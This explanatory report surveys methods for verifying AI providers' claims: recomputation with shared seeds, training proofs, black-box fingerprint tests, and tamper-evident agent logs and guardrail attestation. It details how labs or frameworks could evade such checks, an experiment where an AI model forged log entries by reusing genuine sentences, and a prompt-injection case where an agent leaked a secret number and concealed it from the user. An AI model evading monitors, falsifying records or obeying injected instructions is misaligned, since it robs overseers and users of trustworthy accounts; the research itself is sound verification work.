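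The team also simulated a fault that replaced 1 per cent of tokens with random choices from the most likely ones. This resembles a bug that affected Anthropic's service in 2025. In the hardest case the average score missed the fault, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected it after 10,000 tokens. An auditor could calculate both scores with little extra work. Neither would reliably catch a provider that altered a few words in a single dangerous answer, since unaltered runs sometimes produce large gaps too.

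A simpler check would calculate how improbable the answers are, on average, under the verifier's copy of the model. This doesn't require a shared seed, but Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average looks right. The same adjustment did not defeat Token-DiFR.

Token-DiFR also helps when providers recognise an auditor's questions, because a verifier can instead check answers that ordinary customers received weeks ago. This requires customers to keep their records and the verifier to know the hidden system prompt and the sampling code. The provider must also be unable to choose the seed after reading the prompt, because otherwise it could try many seeds and return whichever answer it preferred.

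The researchers could test the five hosting companies without their help because no seed is needed at temperature zero. Groq's answers were consistent with nearly full 16-bit precision, and Silicon Flow's with the 8-bit version it advertised. A dishonest company could pass the test by using the proper model only for requests at temperature zero. Token-DiFR hasn't been tested with speculative decoding, a common method in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

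### Why matching activations are not enough

Tokens reveal relatively little about a model, because a good model and a slightly worse one usually produce the same tokens. A verifier can learn more from activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. In Activation-DiFR, another method by Karvonen and colleagues, the provider uses a shared random pattern to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model, compresses its activations the same way and measures the distance between the two results. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens.

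An earlier method, TOPLOC, instead records the 128 largest activations in the final layer and their positions. It originally used one threshold for every model, which failed to detect small changes such as quantization. The researchers could detect these changes by calibrating TOPLOC for each model, but the provider then had to send more data than with Activation-DiFR. To detect the lower-precision format for stored text on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of at least 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.56. When the provider and verifier used different chips, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

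However, both methods show only that the recorded activations correspond to the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model once and record the activations. These activations would match the verifier's because the correct model did process that text.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less for catching providers that want to save money, since they would still have to run the correct model. But running a model to read text costs less than running it to write text, so a provider might save something by having a cheaper model write the answer and the correct model read it. The weakness is more serious for safety, because a lab could replace a dangerous answer in its transcripts with a harmless refusal and supply genuine activations for the refusal. Token-DiFR would be much more likely to detect this, since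 the refusal would probably contain several tokens that the model would not have chosen with that seed. The researchers recommend using both methods when an application requires high confidence.

### Checking how a model was trained

A lab may also make claims about training, for example that it kept the questions from the cyberattack test out of the training data. The verifier then has to check a process that may have lasted months.

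Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires the trainer to save checkpoints and the verifier to repeat the stretches of training in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training usually changes them gradually. Arun and colleagues note that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such methods. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which requires less computation. A model temporarily memorizes the examples it has just been trained on, so the verifier can test whether each checkpoint has memorized the right ones. But a model can memorize all the declared data and still have been trained on other data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports tests in which this approach did not reliably detect added examples.

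*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a closed model on their data. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. During training, the company stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later chooses some blocks at random, and a secure enclave in the company's data centre repeats the calculations for those blocks. Each block is small enough to fit in an enclave on an ordinary processor, so the company does not need special GPUs.

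AFTUNE made training Llama 3.1 8B 18 to 36 per cent slower, depending on block size. Even with the largest blocks, the stored numbers took up 131 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 64 terabytes.

The chance of catching the company depends on how many blocks it has to tamper with. For blocks of four layers and eight steps, Jin and colleagues calculated these probabilities:

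| Tampering | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half of the training | 5% | 99.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 10% of those that read the data | 97.8% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

AFTUNE is therefore good at catching a company that skips work to save money, but a company that wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only one block. The customer will miss the change unless that block is in the sample, and would have to check every block to be certain of catching it.

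AFTUNE can also check answers from the finished model, but its allowance for rounding errors could hide tampering. In the 16-bit bf16 format, rounding errors were often as large as the deliberate changes needed to alter the model's output. An attacker would struggle to calculate such changes while a customer waited for an answer, but Jin and colleagues still recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which would make serving a large model considerably more expensive. This problem did not arise in checks on training, where harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding errors.

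AFTUNE also requires the enclave to be trustworthy. Because the customer starts from a hash of the original model, AFTUNE would accept a backdoor that the developer planted before fine-tuning began.

Liu and Sharma try to check a model's whole training run. At every step, their system records hashes of the data and of the training algorithm's internal state, along with a compressed version of the weights. These records show whether each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The system also repeats a random sample of steps, about 1 per cent in the main tests. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by up to 11 per cent. It detected added, removed and swapped data almost every time when the amount was large enough for an effective poisoning attack.

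In those experiments, however, the altered data was spread evenly through training. If the system repeats 1 per cent of training steps, it has about a 95 per cent chance of catching a trainer that tampers with 300 steps, but only about a 10 per cent chance if the trainer tampers with ten. The trainer could therefore reduce its risk of being caught by packing the undeclared data into as few steps as possible.

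The repeated steps also run on the trainer's machines, under the control of a program whose code is deliberately hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or forge this program. This may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, the system's first intended use, but a lab with skilled engineers and a strong motive would have plenty of time to reverse-engineer the program. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but it would require more computation.

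A verifier could use the records to look for the lab's test questions in the training data. Because the search relies on hashes of the text, the lab could avoid detection by rewording the questions. It could also train a second model without keeping any records.

### Who holds the weights

Recomputation requires the verifier, or someone it trusts, to have the model's weights, except in AFTUNE and EigenAI, which can use enclaves. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can check. This suits customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but publication is irreversible and may be unacceptable for a model with dangerous abilities.

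The developer could do the checking itself, since it already has the weights and often wants to know whether other companies are serving its model properly. Moonshot AI, for example, found differences between services hosting its Kimi K2 model. Checks by the developer would protect customers from a careless hosting company but not from a dishonest developer.

Giving a copy of the weights to an auditor or regulator would offer much better protection against the developer. If the developer handed over one model and served another, checks on ordinary customers' answers would expose the difference. But the risk of theft would be greater, since a public agency might find it hard to protect the weights as well as the developer does.

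An enclave lets the auditor use the weights without being able to copy them, but the auditor then has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. Recomputation at least makes the machine easier to guard, because only the checking has to happen there. If the auditor checks one answer in 1,000, and checking an answer is three times faster than generating it, the auditor needs about one GPU for every 3,000 that the provider uses. A neutral company could keep a few dozen GPUs in a locked room much more easily than it could take over the provider's data centres.

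The auditor could also bring its own offline machine into the lab's building and leave the storage there afterwards, so that the weights never leave the building. The lab would want to inspect the machine for hidden transmitters, and the auditor would need to make sure the inspectors didn't tamper with it. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid these arrangements because the lab does all the work with the weights itself, but for now they take so much more computing that recomputation is likely to be more practical wherever the two sides can agree on who guards the machine.

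## Experiments in identifying a model from its answers

Most customers of an AI service have no access to weights, random seeds or attestation reports, and can only send prompts and read the answers. Researchers have developed statistical tests that need only these answers. A test often costs less than a dollar and can expose a provider that carelessly serves the wrong model. The tests are much weaker against a provider that is trying to pass them, and some produce false positives for honest providers.

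### Asking the model its name

Asking a model what it is, the most obvious test, often produces a wrong answer even when nobody is cheating. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 language models misstated their identity. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. In *STEMMA* (2026), most of the models that named the wrong developer claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

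A language model cannot look up its own name, so unless the developer teaches it the name in training or puts it in the system prompt, it produces whatever name its training text makes likely. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, attribute many wrong names to developers training their models on text from other companies' models, usually OpenAI's. Li and colleagues checked whether the models that gave wrong names might be copies of other models. The models' answers were too different for that, so a wrong name is poor evidence that one model has been substituted for another.

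A correct name is no better as evidence, because a provider can write any name into the system prompt. Even a truthful answer usually gives only the model's family. Only one of the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested correctly gave its exact version. Customers could not use such answers to tell a full model from a quantized one.

A model's answer about its own identity can help identify it even when the answer is wrong. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered that it was Phi. LLMmap, a tool for security testers, sends eight questions of various kinds and uses a small neural network to recognise the pattern of answers, called a behavioural fingerprint. It could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 per cent accuracy, under many different system prompts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from answers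 only one token long, which works because models asked for a random number pick some numbers more often than others.

LLMmap picks the most similar model from a list, which doesn't fully meet an auditor's needs because a quantized or retrained copy may still resemble the original more than anything else on the list. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace modified models back to their originals, a task it was not built for, and its top match was correct in only 5 of 22 cases.

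### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the auditor's question as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. The auditor collects answers from the service, collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference copy of the model, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. The test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

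MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer)

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt is a request for three words about the sky. The reference copy returns "clear and blue" and "clear and bright", and the service returns "grey and wet" and "grey and cold". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. A reference answer and a service answer match in only one position, the word "and". The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

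To judge whether 2 is a large value, the auditor shuffles the answers into new groups and recalculates. The only two other ways to split these four answers into pairs both give −1. The real grouping has the highest value of the three, but that would happen by chance a third of the time, so four answers are too few to support a conclusion. With hundreds of answers, the auditor can shuffle them a thousand times and reject the provider's claim if the real value is in the top 5 per cent.

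In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt. They tested for quantization and for watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern so that a provider can later recognise its own text. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 per cent. It was much less likely to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though few customers would mind that substitution.

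The test always detected when the whole model had been replaced, except when the two models were close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it detected the swap about three times in four. It also detected retraining more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, although the test prompts had nothing to do with code. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published.

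### Quantized models and mixed answers

Cai and colleagues examined how well the available tests could detect a provider that secretly saved money by serving a smaller model, an older version or a quantized copy, or by sending only some requests to the substitute. Every test that relied on the service's output failed against at least one of these tactics.

Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the model its name could not reveal a change in its size, version or number format. Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero was unreliable because answers vary even when the provider runs the advertised model. Some services report log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token and carry far more information than the text. But Cai and colleagues concluded that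 ordinary variation between servers defeats tests based on these too.

The MMD test did no better than chance when the provider sent a fifth of requests to the substitute, because the MMD scales with the square of the share of requests diverted. Diverting a fifth of requests produces one twenty-fifth of the MMD of a complete swap, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it.

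### Ranking one answer among many

The Rank-based Uniformity Test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed it partly to be hard for a provider to detect (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026).

The auditor first scores the service's answer using the reference copy. At each position, the reference copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens, ranked 1st, 1st and 4th, the logarithms are 0, 0 and 1.39, and the score is 0.46.

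The reference copy then answers the same prompt several times, and the auditor scores those answers the same way. Suppose five answers score 0, 0.23, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.60. The service's answer scores higher than four of these, so its rank is 4/5 = 0.8. The auditor breaks ties at random.

One rank means little, but over many prompts an honest provider's ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cruder model chooses unlikely tokens more often, which pushes the ranks towards 1. The auditor measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For *n* ranks sorted from lowest to highest, it is

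ω² = 1/(12*n*) + the sum over *i* of ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are close to that and give ω² = 0.03, while ranks of 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1 give 0.47. An honest provider would exceed 0.46 only about one time in 20, so the second set is suspicious.

Zhu and colleagues took 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and compared each of the service's answers with 100 from the reference copy. They also ran the MMD test on 100 answers from the service, ten for each of ten prompts. The table shows how often each test detected a quantized substitute, averaged over every share of diverted requests from none to all. A perfect test would score nearly 1, and one that only raised random false alarms would score about 0.05.

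| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test was better at detecting 4-bit weights, but neither test detected 8-bit weights well. Both were good at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on these.

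### When honest providers fail

Both tests compare the service with a reference copy in one set-up. If an honest provider runs the right weights with a different system prompt, the answers change, and the auditor may conclude that the provider has swapped the model.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often this happens. They added one of three system prompts to five small open-weight models: a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or customer-service instructions of about 50 tokens. The weights were unchanged, so every rejection was a false accusation. The last column of the table shows results for their own method, which examines the model's choice of tools instead of its text.

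| Added system prompt | MMD test | Rank test | LLMmap, adapted | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Short sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 67% | 53% | 20% | 7% |

Real services often make such changes. Providers usually report how many tokens each prompt contained, and a count higher than expected means the provider has added something. Wang and colleagues checked 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that the count did not match the model's official format in 44 per cent of them.

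A small formatting quirk can cause a false accusation. Zhu and colleagues found that one company's service left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model. This shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the service every time. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it about a fifth of the time.

Whether a rejection is false depends on what the provider claimed. If it promised only to use certain weights, an extra system prompt does not break the promise. But a safety evaluation applies to a whole serving configuration, and a regulator would want to know about a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules. A test that ignores system prompts could miss such an instruction. Text tests can detect the change, but an auditor cannot determine from them whether the cause is a dangerous instruction or a blank space. The auditor could reduce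 this problem by asking the provider for its system prompt and giving the same one to the reference copy.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If an auditor checks an honest service every week, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 93 per cent. Lowering the chance per check to 0.1 per cent reduces the yearly chance to about 5 per cent, but the auditor then needs more answers to catch real substitutions.

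### Choices of tools as a fingerprint

AgentProv, published in August 2026, is meant for models that work as agents. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. The test has 20 situations, and the auditor presents each one 50 times with the tools in random order. In one situation, the model has to schedule a team meeting and can choose between four calendar tools with identical descriptions but different names.

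Developers now train models to use tools, and this gives the models strong habits in tool use. Wang and colleagues argue that these habits are part of the weights and rarely change with the wording of the system prompt. The method also works on services that return only the tool call.

The test adds up the squared differences between the reference copy's and the service's shares of each choice. Suppose the reference copy picks three tools 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and the service picks them 40, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. The differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the total is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.18. The auditor then shuffles the choices, as in the MMD test, to see how often chance alone would produce a total this large.

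AgentProv told apart the models in all 630 possible pairs of 36 open-weight models, and never rejected a model when comparing it with itself. The MMD and rank tests also separated every pair, so AgentProv's main advantage is that it makes fewer false rejections. It worked equally well on 12 models when the researchers replaced the tool names with random ones, so it did not depend on familiar names.

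The results on live services are harder to interpret. AgentProv accepted seven of nine services on OpenRouter, while the rank test accepted two and the MMD test one. Five of the nine had probably added a system prompt, which could explain many of the text tests' rejections. But nobody outside those companies knows which model each service was running, so AgentProv may have missed some real substitutions. One reason to suspect this is that, in a separate experiment, AgentProv accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B that both text tests rejected.

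The system prompt can also affect tool choices. When Wang and colleagues added instructions typical of agent software, AgentProv wrongly rejected two of six models. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that AgentProv still relies on a single reference set-up, and that a provider may alter the tool choices by changing its system prompt or sampling settings.

Newer text tests can also reject an unchanged model after a change of settings. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describes one such test, which needs only five prompts and 250 requests and detected most substitutions among 16 models.

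### Providers that adapt

The tests work well against a careless provider that swaps the model, or forgets to update it, and does nothing to hide this. If several audits with a matching system prompt all reject the service, something about it almost certainly differs from the reference. If they all accept it, the auditor can be fairly confident that the provider has not replaced the model outright, though the provider could still be using 8-bit weights or sending a minority of requests to another model.

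A provider that knows about the test can send any test question it recognises to the genuine model, which defeats every test of this kind. The rank test uses ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to evade AgentProv. Instructing a cheaper model to imitate the genuine one did not work, even with examples to copy. Training a cheaper model on the auditor's questions let it evade detection on those questions, but AgentProv detected it using 12 new ones. This supports the advice of Ristea and Mavroudis to keep some questions private.

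Mixing the genuine model with a cheaper one was more successful at evading detection. AgentProv accepted a service that secretly used GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o for half of its requests and, with a newer pair of models, one that used the cheaper model for 60 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve the genuine model so often limits what a provider can gain. But if the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run, diverting half of the requests still cuts the provider's costs by 45 per cent.

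Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) report in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that weaker models adapted to resemble a stronger one consistently passed representative fingerprint tests.

Checks that use a shared random seed, such as the one Karvonen and colleagues developed, are much harder to satisfy, but they require the provider to cooperate.

Cai and colleagues consider software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend secure enclaves instead, which they found reduce speed only modestly. This recommendation makes sense when the concern is a hosting company that wants to save money. But they first made it in April 2025, before that year's attacks on attestation keys, and enclaves offer weaker protection against a determined provider that owns its servers.

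### Who has a reference copy

Nearly all of these tests need authentic answers for comparison. For an open-weight model, the auditor can get them by downloading the weights and running the model. The rank test generally requires such a reference copy, because it uses the copy's full ordering of possible tokens.

For a closed model, the only authentic source is usually the developer's own service, which is enough for checking other companies that resell the model. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models bought directly from OpenAI, and all nine matched. This comparison does not help someone who distrusts OpenAI, since both sets of answers ultimately depend on OpenAI.

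Gao and colleagues suggest using a service's earlier answers as the reference. This shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it was originally what the developer claimed. For the lab and its 12 per cent, the evaluator could collect a few hundred answers to ordinary questions while it has access to the tested model, then put the same questions to the public service later. The evaluator would need to collect the first answers using the public service's system prompt and sampling settings, or an honest lab could fail. However, a dishonest lab would already have seen the questions.

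## Prototypes for checking agent frameworks

An agent can run on exactly the model its provider advertises and still mislead its owner. AgentProv and similar tests check only the model, which reaches files, banks and websites only through the agent framework. The framework can misreport the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and it also writes the log.

### Following one payment

Suppose a company tells an agent to read an invoice from a file and pay it. The invoice is for $800, and the model is genuine.

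| Step | Who could falsify the record, and how | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives its instruction | The framework could add "don't ask for approval" | The company, and the model provider if it keeps the prompts it receives |
| The model asks to read the file | The framework could open a different file | The model provider and whoever runs the file store |
| The framework returns the text | The framework could change the account number | The supplier, which has the original invoice |
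| The model asks to pay $800 | The framework could send a request for $8,000 | The model provider and the bank, whose records would not match |
| The bank confirms the payment | The framework could report a failure, so that the model pays twice, or the bank could confirm a payment it never made | The bank could contradict the framework, and the supplier could contradict the bank |
| The framework writes the log | The framework could leave out the second payment | The bank |

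No outside party can check the whole sequence. The bank has the request for $8,000 but does not know what the model asked for. The model provider knows what the model asked for, but not whether the invoice text it received was in the file. The provider's evidence is also useful only if the provider is independent of the framework, which it is not when a lab tests its own model in its own framework.

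### What frameworks record now

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log.

Frameworks can also lose information when no one is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used framework for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects them and asks for a single call, but records neither the model's message nor the rejection. It dropped messages for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the logs still looked complete. An auditor who regraded transcripts of the lab's cyberattack test could likewise miss some of what the model tried to do.

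Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 logs in one place and mixed the altered logs with the originals. One AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the originals.

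An agent's report on its work contains far less than the log. Across the 5,115 sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), reports mentioned an average of 9.4 per cent of the actions the agents took. Any short report has to leave things out, but a company that read only the report could easily miss a second payment.

### Unaltered logs and complete logs

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if no entry is missing. Many systems protect integrity with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later change to an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the agent framework aider and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs the log omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it included an invented sentence. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes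 from the false entries.

A chain that loses its newest entries also still verifies, because the remaining links are intact. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that approves or refuses each tool call and must save each decision before returning it. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full storage, Shaw compared 155,946 requests with the log and found that no returned decision was missing. When Shaw then let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk, crashes erased seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still verified.

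The tests assumed an honest operator, but a dishonest one could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covered them. The tests also produced more than 4,800 entries for decisions that reached the agent's software late or not at all, so an entry in such a log does not prove that the action took place. An entry can also be useless because it leaves out important details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database request without its contents.

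*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better signatures cannot make up for missing log entries. Suppose the framework logs two payments, both of which the company approved. These may have been the only payments, or the framework may have left out a third that the company did not approve. The signed log is identical in both cases, so any rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both. Such a rule can therefore never safely confirm that the company approved every payment.

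Disproving the claim is easier, because one unapproved payment in the bank's records is enough if the list of approvals is complete and the payment clearly came from the agent. In an example from Zhao, an agent's signed log contains three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. A person who shares the account could have sent the fourth, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the agent sent it.

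If the suspect writes the log and can also act without writing to it, only an outside record can help. The alternative is to prevent unrecorded actions. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls a log complete "by construction" if no action can take effect before its entry is saved. A company could do this by giving the bank password only to a gateway that records every payment before making it. The company would then have to trust whoever runs the gateway and make sure that the agent has no other route to the bank. Ruling out other routes is a much larger problem with undeclared computing.

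If entries go missing by accident, an auditor may be able to estimate how many. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses a method also used to count wild animals. If one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 appear in both, the second log contains 60 per cent of the actions in the first. If it also recorded 60 per cent of all actions, there were 100 in total, and eight are in neither log.

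In tests where the logs lost entries independently, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs using the two logs and a record of the system's final state, but in only 10 using the logs alone. The researchers excluded another 23 runs, and counting those as failures would have left the method unproven by their own standard. A framework hiding a payment would probably omit it from both logs, making the estimate too low.

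### Keeping a second record

Dai and colleagues built an outside record, called a ledger, that collects data at two points the framework cannot bypass. One part stores everything that passes between the framework and the model, and the other records every program the framework starts and every file it changes. The framework cannot write to the ledger, and it has no other route to the model. A short program then compares the ledger with the framework's log to find messages that appear in only one of them.

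In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules for this comparison before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. Among 84 unaltered logs, it flagged only those from which SWE-agent had dropped messages. In an earlier test on more log formats, the rules chosen beforehand flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after they had read the logs.

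They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries undetected. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log. In the payment example, a framework might copy a real "payment confirmed" message as evidence of a payment that never happened. A stricter rule, which lets each genuine message account for only one entry, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round.

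The hardest case is a framework that also falsifies what the model sees. Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before the model saw it, so the model's messages and the log agreed but were both wrong. The second part of the ledger detected the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it had recorded the failing program's exit code. It does not record the program's full output, so it would not catch a framework that changed the account number in an invoice.

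The operator of the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of all 708 exchanges in the strictest test, and every one matched exactly. A company that rents a model from an unrelated provider could make the same comparison, but a regulator investigating the provider could not rely on the provider's copies.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

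Proof-of-Guardrail, the design by Jin and colleagues that attests a safety filter, makes a narrower claim about the framework. A business that sells access to an agent wants to prove that it applies a public guardrail without revealing how the agent works. The procedure has five steps:

1. The business puts the guardrail inside a small public program, and an enclave measures this program as it loads.
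2. The business then loads its private agent, which stays secret because it is not part of the measurement.
3. The public program passes the customer's message to the agent and applies the guardrail to the answer. It can also check tool calls, such as payments.
4. It hashes the message and the answer together, and the enclave signs this hash along with the measurement.
5. The customer computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the message and answer, and compares both with the signed document.

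The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. Customers' checks caught every simulated attempt to change the guardrail's code, the signed document or the answer. Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25 to 38 per cent longer in the enclave. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking the signature took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a server that cost 19 cents an hour, or less than $5 a day, which is 18.5 times the price of the server needed without it (about one cent an hour).

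The guarantee has gaps even if the enclave is secure. For one guardrail, the program relied on an outside service to run Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The signed document proves that the program sent the text to that service, but not which model the service ran. The private agent could also bypass the guardrail if it could run commands inside the enclave, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only text prompts to be loaded there.

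Jin and colleagues warn mainly about a business that tricks its own guardrail. It can privately test different wordings against the public code until it finds one that gets harmful answers through, each with a valid proof. Guardrails also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In the researchers' test, Llama Guard 3 missed 46 per cent of the unsafe examples. The researchers therefore say that nobody should advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

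### Declaring what leaves an enclave

If the whole agent runs in an enclave, the provider cannot read the company's data, but the agent still has to send some of it out to do its job. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that nothing derived from a user's data may leave the enclave until the system has declared the exact data, the recipient and the reason. Before paying the invoice, for example, the agent would have to declare the whole payment request, including the amount and the account number.

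The CORDE system writes each declaration to a ledger in a separate enclave, waits for confirmation that the ledger has saved it, and only then sends the data. Programmers mark the data that comes from a user, and an automatic check rejects code that could send that data out without a declaration.

A provider might try to write declarations to one ledger and show the user another. To prevent this, each ledger creates its own signing key inside its enclave. When the user connects, the attested agent service reports which ledger key it is tied to, and the user later accepts only records signed under that key. The ledger also numbers each user's declarations. When the user asks for them, the ledger signs the latest number together with the user's nonce. If that number is 57, the user knows to expect declarations 1 through 57.

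Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks in a simulation of everyday apps. The declarations raised the average time per task from 153.7 to 154.3 seconds. The server that received the agent's tool requests kept its own count, and all 13,402 requests matched a declaration. When the researchers made the ledger fail, the agent did not send the data. The user's software also rejected altered, missing and outdated records.

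CORDE does not assess whether a disclosure is wise. In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number, told it not to share the number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent the number and told the user only the opening hours, but the declaration showed exactly what it had sent and where.

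A provider could leak data without leaving a readable trace by hiding it in an innocent-looking message or encrypting it before declaring it. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers won't do this because the declaration would remain as evidence. They also exclude leaks through timing and anything the recipient later does with the data. Users have to trust the chip makers and several parts of the software that the automatic check does not cover, including the program that runs the model. If the ledger crashes and loses its keys, users get an error instead of their records. A provider could cause such a crash on purpose, and users might be unable to tell it from an accident.

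### Who signs the receipt

Many projects now produce a signed receipt for each tool call, and the value of a receipt depends mainly on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent framework, which is the software that runs the agent, signs the receipts. This helps catch errors in a model's output, such as a report of five search results when the search found three, but a framework built to deceive could sign false receipts.

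Model providers can sign the calls that their models make, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four vendors did so. These signatures let the provider confirm that nobody has changed a call, but outsiders cannot use them to verify where it came from.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the service receiving the call should sign a receipt for it. In the proposed design, Sello, the agent presents a signed pass that contains its owner's public encryption key. If the service is a bank, it carries out the payment, writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, signs it and adds it to a public append-only log. The framework never has the bank's signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, excluding the time to send it to the log.

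Figuera compares eight schemes and credits only Sello with signing by the receiving service. That seems to understate Signet a little, since Figuera also says that the tool's server signs its responses in Signet.

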